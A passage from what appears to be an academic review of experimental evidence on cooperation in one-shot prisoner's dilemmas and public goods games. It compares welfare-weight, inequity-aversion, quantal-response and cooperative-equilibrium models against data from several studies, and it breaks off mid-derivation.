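Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied only the reward for mutual cooperation, R. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, 348 people each made a single choice, with R set at $3, $4, $5 or $6 and the other payoffs fixed at T = $7, P = $2 and S = $1. Players also guessed the overall cooperation rate, and their guesses closely tracked the real rate. The thresholds in the third column are therefore for a player who believes that the others cooperate at the observed rate.

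| Reward R | Threshold if sure the other cooperates | Threshold at the observed rate | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 1 | 0.39 | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.39 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 60% |

Cooperation rose at every step. The model explains most of the rise but not the first step, where cooperation went up by 11 points although the threshold stayed the same. When R is 3, two cooperators earn 6 dollars in total, and a cooperator and a defector earn 8, so a player who cares about the total should want to do the opposite of her partner. Charness and colleagues note that games between such players can have several equilibria. They say this happens for weights from 1/5 to 1/2 when R is 3, but that range applies to the game in which R is 5.

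Changing R affects both the gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R) and the gain from mutual cooperation (R − P). In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) tried to separate the effects of different payoffs by comparing 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. She measured risk as (P − S)/P, the proportion of P a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and temptation as (T − R)/T. In one-shot games, risk best explained the differences in cooperation. She therefore suggested that policymakers would do better to reduce the risk of cooperating than the temptation to defect.

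In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) re-analysed her 73 games without lasting partners. Some were not true prisoner's dilemmas, and in others a cooperator and a defector together earned at least as much as two cooperators. When the researchers removed both kinds, leaving 36 games, the estimated effect of risk fell from −0.26 to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of the proportional gain from cooperating together, (R − P)/R, hardly changed. Because the sample was small and the games differed in their instructions and participants, Gächter and colleagues also ran their own experiments.

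They built eight games from every combination of high and low values of the three measures. In one experiment, students at the University of Nottingham and workers on Mechanical Turk played all eight and learned the results only at the end. In another, about 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers each played one game. In the table, "never" means that even a player with a weight of 1 would defect.

| T, R, P, S | Threshold if sure the other cooperates | Threshold if sure the other defects | Threshold at even odds | Students, all eight games | Online, all eight games | Online, one game |
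|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 90 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600, 500, 200, 20 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800, 500, 200, 90 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800, 500, 200, 20 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600, 500, 400, 180 | 0.31 | never | 0.62 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600, 500, 400, 40 | 0.22 | never | 0.70 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800, 500, 400, 180 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
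| 800, 500, 400, 40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

If a player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, lowering S raises the threshold by at most 0.08 and raising T raises it by 0.07 to 0.15. Shrinking the gain from cooperating together raises it by more than 0.3. The welfare-weight model therefore predicts that this gain matters most and S least. Gächter and colleagues found that the gain was the only factor that affected cooperation in every experiment, and that lowering S had no significant effect in any. A higher T reduced cooperation only among people who played several games, perhaps because seeing the temptation change drew attention to it.

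In 1967, Anatol Rapoport proposed predicting cooperation from K = (R − P)/(T − S). The even-odds threshold equals (1 − K)/(1 + K), so it falls as K rises. In the cost-benefit game, the threshold is c/b. Evidence that cooperation rises with K is therefore also evidence for the welfare-weight model's prediction. Across the eight games, the rank correlation between K and cooperation was 0.90 among the students and about 0.6 in each online experiment.

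However, payoffs had only a weak effect on cooperation online. Among people who played one game, 61 per cent cooperated at a threshold of 0.26 and 53 per cent at 0.77. If welfare weights explained all of this cooperation, about half of the online players would have to value a stranger's money at more than three quarters of their own.

Participants' beliefs also fit the model poorly. Greed exceeded fear in three of the four games that Charness and colleagues' participants played, so those who expected cooperation should have needed a higher weight to cooperate. But cooperators expected more cooperation than defectors did. Gächter and colleagues found the same positive link between beliefs and cooperation. Perhaps people want to treat others as they expect to be treated, which is reciprocity and not a fixed weight. Or perhaps people who cooperate for any reason assume that others are like them.

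Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested concern for the total against concern for equality by making the payoffs from mutual cooperation unequal. They kept T, P and S at 7, 2 and 1 and compared a game in which two cooperators earned 4 each with one in which they earned 4 and 6. For the player who would earn 4, cooperating with a cooperator lowers their own payoff by 3 in both games, but raises the other player's by 5 in the unequal game and 3 in the equal one. The threshold is therefore 0.6 in the unequal game and 1 in the equal one, yet players who would earn 4 cooperated significantly less in the unequal game.

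For the player who would earn 6, the threshold falls from 1 to 1/3, yet cooperation was almost the same, at 36 per cent compared with 34.7. Players' beliefs could explain part of this, but a constant welfare weight predicts more cooperation from both players in the unequal game unless their expectations of each other also change a great deal. Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality matters more than the total. The player who would earn less was reluctant to cooperate, which also fits the dictator games, where people gave little weight to someone richer than themselves.

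### Selfish players who make mistakes

A defender of pure self-interest can say that cooperators want only money and sometimes choose badly. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey made this idea precise in 1995 with *quantal response equilibrium*. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and each player's expected payoffs take the others' mistakes into account. In the most common version, the logit version, a player chooses option s with probability

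e^(λ × expected payoff of s) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all options).

The number λ measures how sensitive players are to money. If λ is 0, they choose at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the best response.

In a prisoner's dilemma with two options, let D be the extra amount a player expects to earn by defecting. The formula then becomes

probability of cooperating = 1/(1 + e^(λD)).

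Since defecting is dominant, D is positive whatever the other player does. The denominator is therefore above 2 for any positive λ, and the probability of cooperating is below 50 per cent. Even players who choose at random cooperate only half the time, so the model cannot predict a rate above 50 per cent. Capraro and Halpern reject the model because cooperation can rise well above this ceiling. In Gächter and colleagues' one-game experiment, cooperation averaged 55 per cent across all eight games. With about 1,600 players, chance would almost never produce that average if the true rate were 50 per cent or less. But the students cooperated less than half the time in all eight games, so the ceiling alone does not rule out mistakes as the explanation for their cooperation.

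How cooperation responds to payoffs also tests the model. In the cost-benefit game, D is always c, so the model predicts that a larger benefit will not change cooperation. In Capraro and colleagues' experiment, each extra cent transferred cost a cent, so the model predicts that giving nothing will be the most common choice and giving everything the least common. Instead, giving everything was the most common choice, and more people did so as the benefit rose.

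With Charness and colleagues' payoffs, D does fall as R rises, because a player gains less by exploiting a cooperator. If we choose λ to match the 23 per cent who cooperated when R was 3, the model predicts cooperation rates of 25, 29 and 33 per cent in the other three games, but the observed rates were 34, 51 and 60 per cent. So mistakes by selfish players can make cooperation rise with R, but by much less than it did.

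Players may also have misunderstood the game. *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (2018) covers 31 one-shot prisoner's dilemma studies that checked for this by having every player first answer four comprehension questions correctly. One question asked which choice would earn the player the most money, so anyone who then cooperated had already identified the more profitable choice.

Mistakes still affect the data. Two thirds of Gächter and colleagues' students cooperated in some games and defected in others, as people with different thresholds would. But 30 per cent of the students and 36 per cent of the online workers at least once cooperated when the gain from mutual cooperation was small and defected when it was large, with risk and temptation held fixed. Someone with a stable weight would rarely do this. Many of the online workers who played one game also seem to have expected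 the other player to pick whichever option was labelled A, regardless of the payoffs. The experimenters assigned the labels at random, so people who chose by label would cooperate about half the time, which would pull cooperation rates towards 50 per cent and make payoffs appear to matter less.

A more plausible model combines mistakes with a concern for others, as Hashidate does in a framework that includes logit quantal response equilibrium as a special case. In the cost-benefit game, a player with welfare weight α cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(λ(c − αb))), which exceeds 50 per cent whenever α is above c/b. Each person's chance of cooperating would rise gradually with the benefit instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Capraro and colleagues could not tell whether individuals behave this way or have different fixed thresholds, because each player chose at only one ratio.

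## Public goods games: concern for the group or confusion about the rules

In a linear public goods game, the most profitable contribution is zero, which is also the lowest a player can make. A player who misunderstands the game can therefore err only by giving too much, and every such mistake looks like cooperation. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, points out that behaviour comes much closer to the theory in experiments on competing firms and shared resources, where the equilibrium lies between the extremes and people can err in either direction.

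### What players typically do

According to Andreoni's account of the earlier experiments, players in ten-round games generally contribute about half of their endowment at first and 15 to 25 per cent by the tenth round. The same decline occurs when the experimenter reshuffles the groups after every round, so players are not simply building a reputation early and exploiting it later.

*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) combined 27 studies covering 711 groups. Groups cooperated more when the marginal return γ was higher, when players could communicate and when the same people stayed together, and less when the players had taken part in such experiments before. Contributions can also be well above the usual range. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), 7,100 people played online under 360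 different sets of rules, and groups that could not punish one another contributed about 73 per cent of their endowments. But some of those groups could chat, and in some games the money started in the common fund and players could take it out, so we can infer little from the figure about a standard game.

The pure self-interest model predicts no contributions in any round. The welfare-weight model predicts that contributions rise with the marginal return γ, because a higher γ lowers the threshold weight. It does not predict the decline in contributions over rounds, since a player with a fixed weight who makes no mistakes should contribute as much in the tenth round as in the first.

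The effect of the marginal return is not clear evidence of concern for the group either. A higher γ brings more to the others, but it also makes contributing cheaper for the giver. Selfish players who make mistakes, as in quantal response equilibrium, would also contribute more when mistakes cost less.

### Varying the giver's return and the others' return separately

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated the effects of concern for the group and confusion about the rules. They gave each of 32 students 25 tokens in each of ten games. A student earned 5 cents for each token kept. Each token contributed returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver, for a net cost of 3 cents or 1 cent. It also earned every other member of the group between 2 and 12 cents. Groups had two or four members. The students learned nothing about each other's choices until the end, when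 a die roll decided which game would count for money.

The table orders the ten games by their threshold weight.

| Other players | Cost to giver (cents) | Gain to each other player (cents) | Threshold weight | Average contribution (of 25 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.17 | 10.5 |
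| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.08 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.06 | 14.3 |

In the seven games where contributing a token costs a player 1 cent, average contributions range from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens and are higher where the others gain more. Selfish players who make mistakes would contribute the same amount in all seven, because the games differ only in ways that don't affect a player's own earnings.

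The welfare-weight model does better. It implies that dividing the cost by three should have the same effect as multiplying the others' gain by three. In the first game in the table, a token costs the giver 3 cents and brings each of three others 2 cents, and students contributed 4.9 tokens on average. The average rose to 10.7 when the cost was 1 cent, and to 10.5 when the cost stayed at 3 cents but the gain was 6 cents. Equal proportional changes in cost and gain therefore had about the same effect, although Goeree and colleagues conclude that the cost matters most.

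The model fits less well when the number of recipients changes. Students gave more when the whole gain went to one person than when three people shared it, in all three pairs of games that allow the comparison (7.7 tokens against 4.9, 11.7 against 10.7, and 14.5 against 10.6). If they had weighed only their own payoff against the total, they would have given the same amount in both cases.

### Estimating altruism and error together

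Goeree and colleagues then fitted a model in which each student cares about the others' earnings and also makes mistakes. A student contributes x tokens with a probability proportional to

e^(U(x)/μ),

where U(x) is the student's own expected payoff plus α times the sum of the others' payoffs. The error parameter μ is the inverse of λ in quantal response equilibrium, so a higher μ means more random choices. Students who chose entirely at random would contribute 12.5 tokens on average.

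The best estimates were 0.10 for α and 19 for μ, both clearly different from zero. An α of 0.10 means that the average student would give up at most 10 cents to bring someone else a dollar. That α is much lower than the single weight of about 0.27 estimated from Charness and Rabin's games.

An error parameter of 19 is large. If we keep it and set α to zero, the formula gives an average contribution of 9.6 tokens where a token costs 1 cent and 5.4 where it costs 3 cents. The average across the ten games is 8.4 tokens, compared with the 10.4 that students contributed. On these estimates, about four fifths of the contributions would occur even if nobody cared about anyone else, and concern for others mainly explains why contributions are higher in some games than in others.

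The linear model probably overstates the role of error, because it counts every partial contribution as a mistake, so a student who deliberately gives about half each time looks careless. Giving each student a separate α greatly improved the fit but lowered μ only from 19 to 17. The individual weights ranged from −0.5 to 0.45, and 23 of the 29 that the researchers could estimate were positive. They could not estimate weights for the other three students, who never contributed anything.

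Goeree and colleagues used the same data to test two rival motives. One was *warm glow*, the pleasure of giving regardless of how much good it does. A model with warm glow in place of altruism fitted worse, and in a model with both, the estimate for warm glow was indistinguishable from zero. The other was Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. The estimated dislike of being behind was negative, at −0.22, meaning that students who were behind preferred the others to earn even more.

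### When each person sees only one game

The students in Goeree and colleagues' experiment saw all ten games on one handout, and they revised 57 of their 320 choices before handing it in. People who can compare games may respond to differences that they would ignore if they saw each game alone.

Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, had each person make one decision in one game. Groups had four members, and the marginal return was either 0.4 or 0.8. The higher return lowers the threshold weight from 0.50 to 0.08. The main comparison covered 716 people, drawn from the British public online and from Austrian students online and in a laboratory. Doubling the return changed contributions by −0.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). In a third condition, the researchers doubled the return and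 halved the endowment, which keeps each person's payoff from full cooperation the same as at 0.4. Contributions there were 4.7 points higher than at 0.4, a difference that chance could explain. A second experiment, with 640 contributors in a more complex game, also found no effect.

Two of the games in the table above differ in the same way, since raising both returns from 2 to 4 cents raises γ from 0.4 to 0.8. Contributions in those games rose from 4.9 to 10.6 tokens, or from 20 to 42 per cent of the endowment. In the study by Struwe and colleagues, contributions were already between 40 and 50 per cent and stayed in that range.

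This result is hard to explain with the welfare-weight model unless very few participants had a weight between 0.08 and 0.50. It is equally hard to explain as mistakes by selfish players, because the cost of contributing a unit fell from 0.6 to 0.2. The participants did not choose at random, since those who said they wanted to increase social welfare contributed about 24 points more than others. But a higher return did not increase the number of these participants or the amount they contributed. They seem to have cared about helping the group without calculating how much each unit would help.

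Struwe and colleagues note that earlier evidence for the marginal-return effect came mostly from repeated games or from people who considered several returns in turn. But Charness and colleagues and Capraro and colleagues each found that cooperation rose with the benefit in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas where each player made a single decision. It is an open question why a single decision responds to the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the public goods game.

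### Removing the reasons to be kind

A more direct way to measure confusion is to change the game so that contributing cannot help the group, and to see who contributes anyway. Andreoni did this with groups of five, who played ten rounds with 60 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.5. He reshuffled the groups after every round and compared three versions:

- *Regular*: the standard game.
- *Rank*: players earned money according to how their score ranked in the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest.
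- *RegRank*: players earned money as in the standard game but also saw their rank.

In the Rank version, contributing nothing is still the best choice for a selfish player, but the group's total earnings are fixed. A player with any welfare weight below 1 should therefore contribute nothing, and Andreoni attributes the remaining contributions to confusion. He attributes the difference between RegRank and Rank to kindness, because players in those two versions had the same information.

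Over the ten rounds, players contributed 44 per cent of their tokens in the Regular version, 23 per cent in RegRank and 13 per cent in Rank. Andreoni counted any contribution, however small, as a cooperative choice. He classified 43 per cent of these choices as kindness and 33 per cent as confusion, and could not classify the rest. The result looks less decisive if we count tokens instead of choices. Kindness then accounts for 23 per cent of contributions in the Regular version and confusion for 28 per cent, and nearly half could be either.

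The unclassified half comes from showing players their rank, which cut contributions by about half even though the Regular and RegRank versions had the same payoffs. The ranks may have shown confused players that free riders earn more, or they may have shifted players' attention from helping the group to beating it. A model with a fixed weight on total welfare can fit the first explanation but not the second.

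In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had 20 University of Arizona students play in groups of four, while 32 others each played with three computers. Before choosing in each round, the students with computer partners learned how much the computers would contribute and were reminded that their own choice could not affect it. Their contributions could not benefit anyone else, but they still contributed 29 per cent of their tokens, compared with 53 per cent in the groups of people. Houser and Kurzban therefore attribute 54 per cent of contributions in the standard game to confusion.

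The table shows the contributions in each experiment that can be attributed to concern for others, as a percentage of the endowment. Andreoni's figure is a range because the contributions he left unclassified could reflect either concern for others or confusion.

| Experiment | Round | Standard game | Game in which the group could not gain | Left for concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | First | 56 | 33 | 13 to 23 |
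| Andreoni | Last | 27 | 5 | 4 to 21 |
| Andreoni | All ten | 44 | 13 | 10 to 32 |
| Houser and Kurzban | First | 62 | 46 | 16 |
| Houser and Kurzban | Last | 51 | 14 | 37 |
| Houser and Kurzban | All ten | 53 | 29 | 24 |

The two experiments agree most closely on the first round, where both leave roughly 15 to 20 points. That round is also the most relevant to one-shot games, which have only one round, but players understand the game least at that point.

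Neither method isolates confusion perfectly. Andreoni's payment by rank is harder to understand than the standard game and may have created confusion, while Houser and Kurzban's computers made the game easier to understand and may have reduced it. Students playing with computers might also contribute in order to save the experimenter money or avoid seeming greedy. However, Houser and Kurzban's groups of people stayed together for all ten rounds, so selfish players had a reason to contribute early on to encourage the others, and some of the 24 points may reflect this strategy.

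### Players who respond to computers as they do to people

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) went further and argued that the standard game gives almost no evidence of concern for others. According to ZME Science, participants in their experiment played with computers first, and then had to confirm on screen that they were about to play with real people. Their contributions depended on what they expected their group mates to contribute, in the same way whether the group mates were people or computers. People cannot be matching a computer's contributions out of fairness to it, so they may not be matching other people's contributions out of fairness either.

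The order of the games weakens this inference somewhat. Players who had settled on a rule while playing with computers might have kept using it with people out of habit.

In an earlier experiment without computer partners, Burton-Chellew and West (2013) ran three versions of the game. Players in one version did not know that their contributions benefited anyone, but they behaved much like the players who did know. In an account for PsyPost, the researchers describe a simple rule, payoff-based learning, that helped to explain choices in all three versions. Under this rule, players who change their contribution continue in the same direction if their earnings rise and reverse the change if their earnings fall. A rule in which players judged success by how much money the others made was not significant in any version.

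If this is right, concern for the group explains very little of what people contribute. But similar averages can have different causes. People who know nothing about how a game works have no reason to choose either extreme, and would contribute moderate amounts on average. People who understand the game but are torn between their own interest and the group's might do the same.

### Whether better instructions remove the confusion

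In the main reply, *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that players in earlier experiments were confused because they had too little training. In their own two experiments, players had to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. When then asked how much they should contribute to earn the most if the others had contributed 30 units in total, only 2.5 per cent of players answered wrongly in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second. Players contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of behaviour types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences are crucial when people play with people, and that those who contribute when playing with computers may be following a social norm.

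Two groups of critics answered within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in the second experiment, 74 per cent of players who had passed the quiz still gave the wrong answer to a question from the 2016 study. The question was whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't. A player can work out the best reply to a contribution of 30 and still get this question wrong, for example by thinking that their own choice might influence the others' choices in the same round. In Capraro and Halpern's model, translucent players cooperate because they hold a similar belief, which here counts as confusion.

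The critics also cite a larger experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, in which about 40 per cent of 2,042 participants failed a question like the one Wang and colleagues used, even though they too had passed a quiz. Wang and colleagues found no link between errors on the 2016 question and players' behaviour types, but with only 72 players they could easily have missed one.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that the extra training reduced confusion. Even after the training, players contributed substantial amounts when playing with computers. In Fosgaard's experiment, some people misjudged which contribution earned them the most, and some misjudged which was best for the group. People who make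 the second mistake may care about the group's total and still give too little, so confusion can make people seem less concerned for the group than they are, as well as more.

In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. This is good advice for future experiments, but it does not show how much of the cooperation in past ones came from confusion. The finding that holds up best is that trained players contributed more when people could benefit. That is hard to explain without some concern for others, or at least a norm that applies more strongly to people than to machines.

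### Why contributions fall

The decline in contributions over rounds does not by itself settle the dispute. Contributions should fall if confused players learn to contribute less, but they should also fall if kind players become disappointed with the free riders in their group and stop giving.

Andreoni's figures support the view that cooperation declines because people become disappointed. The share of players who contributed in the Rank version fell from 65 per cent in the first round to 7.5 per cent in the last, so most of the confusion disappeared. He measured kindness as the gap between RegRank and Rank in the share of players who contributed nothing. This gap grew from 25 to 45 percentage points by the fifth round, then shrank to 27.5. He interprets this as people understanding the game, continuing to cooperate for a while, and then giving up.

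Houser and Kurzban argue the opposite, that learning can explain the whole decline, because contributions fell by 32 points with computers and by only 11 with people. But their method assumes that confusion fell equally in both conditions. If it did, contributions due to social motives must have risen from 16 points to 37 while everyone was watching others give less. It is more likely that students learned faster with computers, whose contributions they knew in advance.

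In an ordinary game, the two processes are hard to separate because low contributions from group mates also lower a player's earnings. A disappointed cooperator reacts to the contributions and a learner reacts to the earnings, but both give less in the next round.

An experimenter can separate learning from payoffs from conditional cooperation by controlling whether players see their own payoffs and whether they see their group mates' contributions. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* did this with 616 participants. Contributions declined most when players saw their payoffs, whether or not they also saw what others gave. More than half the participants said that they wanted to make as much money as possible, though a sizeable minority did not. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*,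 Burton-Chellew and West compared the speed of the decline across 237 published games and also found that learning from payoffs fitted the data best.

Other evidence suggests that learning alone does not explain why contributions decline. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information. It found that simple learning cannot produce the kind of decline usually attributed to people who cooperate only if others do. Contributions also recover when an experimenter unexpectedly announces that the game will begin again, which is called the *restart effect*. People who had learned that contributing loses them money should not forget it at the announcement. The University of Trento's *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* presents work that attributes the effect to self-interest combined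 with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, not to kindness.

In the welfare-weight model, if players only learn, their weights can stay fixed while their errors shrink, and contributions should settle at the share of people whose weight is above the threshold. In Andreoni's standard game, where the threshold is 0.25, 55 per cent of players still contributed something in the tenth round. If players instead become disappointed, their weights must fall when others behave selfishly, as they did in Charness and Rabin's experiments, and a weight measured in the first round will overstate what the same person will give later.

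## Larger groups: where a single weight on total welfare fails

A player with a welfare weight adds up what everyone else gains and multiplies the sum by α. Ten people gaining 3 cents each count the same as one person gaining 30 cents, so group size should affect cooperation only if it changes that sum. Barcelo and Capraro tested this by enlarging the group in two one-shot games. A larger group raises the others' total gain in only one of them.

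### Two games with opposite results

The first was the public goods game with an endowment of 10 cents and a marginal return of 0.5, played in groups of 4 or 40. A player who contributes everything loses a net 5 cents in either group. The others gain a total of 15 cents in the small group and 195 cents in the large one.

The second was an *N-person prisoner's dilemma*. Each player has 10 cents and either keeps it or gives it away, and a gift becomes 30 cents that the other players share equally. In a pair the partner receives all 30 cents, and in a group of eleven each of the ten others receives 3. In general, if C of the other players cooperate, a player earns

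bC/(N − 1) − c by cooperating, and bC/(N − 1) by defecting.

Cooperating costs a player c whatever the others do and gives the others b in total, so the threshold weight on total welfare is c/b, or 1/3, in a group of any size.

Barcelo and Capraro randomly assigned American workers on Mechanical Turk to one of the four versions. They excluded anyone who got any of four comprehension questions wrong, including which choice would earn the player the most and which would earn the others the most.

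| Game | Group size | Participants | Threshold weight | Gave nothing | Gave everything | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 62 | 0.33 | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Public goods | 40 | 66 | 0.03 | 21% | 61% | 69% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 75 | 0.33 | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 78 | 0.33 | 74% | 26% | 26% |

Average contributions to the public good rose from 3.92 to 6.91 cents, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (rank-sum test, p = 0.0002). Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 16 percentage points, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.04), and with so few players the true fall could be anywhere from about 1 to 30 points.

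The welfare-weight model predicts the rise in public goods contributions, because everyone whose weight lies between the two thresholds, 1/3 and about 0.026, should switch from giving nothing to giving everything. It wrongly predicts no change in the prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold stays at 1/3.

### Three cooperation rates at one threshold

The four-person public goods game and both versions of the prisoner's dilemma have a threshold of 1/3, so the model predicts the same cooperation rate for all three. The observed rates were 31, 41 and 26 per cent.

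Together, these differences are not conclusive, since chance would produce a spread this wide about one time in nine. They also depend on how we count the fifth of public goods players who gave only part of their money. By the average share given, the public goods game (39 per cent) almost matches the prisoner's dilemma in pairs (41 per cent), and only the group of eleven differs clearly. Other researchers' pairs cooperated at 58 and 65 per cent at the same threshold, so cooperation varies more between experiments than it did within this one. But Barcelo and Capraro recruited all their players the same way and assigned them at random, which removes many of the reasons separate experiments differ.

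If the fall in cooperation in the group of eleven is real, it weakens the premise that weights carry over from one game to another. Weights estimated in pairs would predict 41 per cent cooperation in groups of eleven, and that prediction would be wrong even though the cost, the total gain, the wording and the pool of participants were the same. The premise could still hold if people have stable concerns that a weight on the total describes badly, or if they care about the total but also respond to what they expect others to do. Each rival model adopts one of these explanations.

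### Four models compared

Inequity aversion makes the opposite errors. Suppose a player expects everyone else to cooperate. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains her c and puts her ahead of each other player by c + b/(N − 1), because she keeps her own money and each of them misses a share of her gift. She cooperates if g, her dislike of being ahead, is at least

c / (c + b/(N − 1)).

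The minimum g needed for cooperation rises from 1/4 in a pair to 0.77 in a group of eleven, so cooperation should fall. Barcelo and Capraro's proof mistakenly divides the cost term by N − 1 as well, which exaggerates the effect but doesn't change its direction. In the public goods game, a free rider is ahead of every contributor by exactly the amount he kept. Contributing therefore requires g ≥ 1 − γ, which is 0.5 for both 4 and 40 players, so the model cannot explain why contributions rose.

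Charness and Rabin's fuller formula, in which people also care about the lowest payoff, gets both directions right. Barcelo and Capraro leave the calculation to the reader. If the others cooperate, one more cooperator raises the lowest payoff by b/(N − 1) in the prisoner's dilemma, which is 30 cents in a pair but only 3 in a group of eleven. With λ as the concern for others and δ as the share of it that goes to the worst-off player, a player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if λ is at least

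c / [(1 − δ)b + δc + δb/(N − 1)],

and a player in the public goods game contributes if λ is at least

(1 − γ) / [(1 − γ) + δγ + (1 − δ)(γN − 1)].

In the three games that shared a threshold of 1/3, the threshold becomes 1/(3 + δ) for the pair, 1/(3 − δ) for the four-person public goods game and 1/(3 − 1.7δ) for the group of eleven. For any positive δ, the pair should therefore cooperate most and the group of eleven least, as observed.

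The size of the effect is harder to explain. A player in a pair who doubts her partner also has to consider that cooperating alone would leave her worst off. If players expect others to cooperate at the rates in the table and δ is 1/2, the three thresholds are 0.43, 0.46 and 0.47. They are still in the same order, but a 16-point fall would require many people to have a λ in that narrow range.

Barcelo and Capraro also extended Capraro's cooperative equilibrium to larger groups. As with two players, the probability that another player leaves the coalition equals the threshold weight, so it is 1/3 in three of the four versions and 1/39 in the large public goods game. The chance that nobody leaves is

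(1 − probability of leaving)^(N − 1).

If anyone does leave, the forecast assumes the worst, that the player ends up cooperating alone. The predictions follow from these steps:

- With 4 players in the public goods game, the chance that nobody leaves is (2/3)³, about 30 per cent. The forecast is 20 cents with that probability and 5 cents otherwise, or 9.4 cents on average. Keeping the endowment pays 10, so the players contribute nothing.
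- With 40 players, the chance that nobody leaves is 36 per cent, and full cooperation would pay 200 cents. The forecast is 76 cents, and the smallest equal contribution that brings everyone that much is 3.46 cents.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair cooperates with probability 1/2, as in Capraro's original model. With eleven players, the chance that all ten others stay is under 2 per cent, and nobody cooperates.

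The table compares the four models. For the first three, it gives the smallest g, α or λ at which a player who expects the others to cooperate will also cooperate. For the cooperative equilibrium, it gives the predicted rate.

| Model | Free parameters | Public goods, 4 | Public goods, 40 | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 | Prisoner's dilemma, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
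| Welfare weight alone | 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total and worst-off player, δ = 1/2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Cooperative equilibrium | 0 | 0% | 35% | 50% | 0% |
| Observed average share given | | 39% | 69% | 41% | 26% |

The cooperative equilibrium gets both directions right, but three of its four predictions are far off. It predicts the rise in the public goods game fairly well (3.46 cents against the observed 2.99), but the contributions it predicts are 3 to 4 cents too low in both groups. In the prisoner's dilemma it predicts no cooperation in any group of four or more at these payoffs, yet a quarter of players cooperated in groups of eleven. Barcelo and Capraro suggest allowing for players' mistakes, as quantal response equilibrium does. That would probably help, but it would add a parameter.

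They also argue that the cooperative equilibrium explains both results with one cause, a tendency to maximise total welfare, whereas the fuller welfare formula needs two. This is only half right, because the predicted fall in cooperation in larger prisoner's dilemma groups comes from pessimism about other people: a larger group has more players who might defect. A player who cared about the total and expected everyone else to cooperate would cooperate just as much in a group of eleven as in a smaller one.

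### A public good that stops growing

Many real public goods have a limit. Once a hospital has enough blood for its patients, further donations save nobody. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, built such a limit into an experiment with 1,195 American workers in groups of twelve sizes, from 3 to 100. Each worker could pay 10 cents to give everyone in the group, including themselves, 5 cents. Only the first ten payments counted, so anyone who paid after that lost 10 cents and helped nobody.

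Medium-sized groups cooperated most. In the fitted lines, cooperation rises by about 22 points between groups of 3 and 15, then falls by about 15 points between groups of 15 and 100. Capraro and Barcelo placed the turning point at 15 because that size had the highest cooperation rate, which makes both slopes look more certain than they are. A regression with a squared term for group size showed no significant effect.

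The welfare-weight model predicts a hump too. Let r be a player's believed chance that fewer than ten others will pay, so that her own payment counts. Paying costs her 10 − 5r cents on average and brings the others 5r(N − 1), so her threshold is

(2 − r) / (r(N − 1)).

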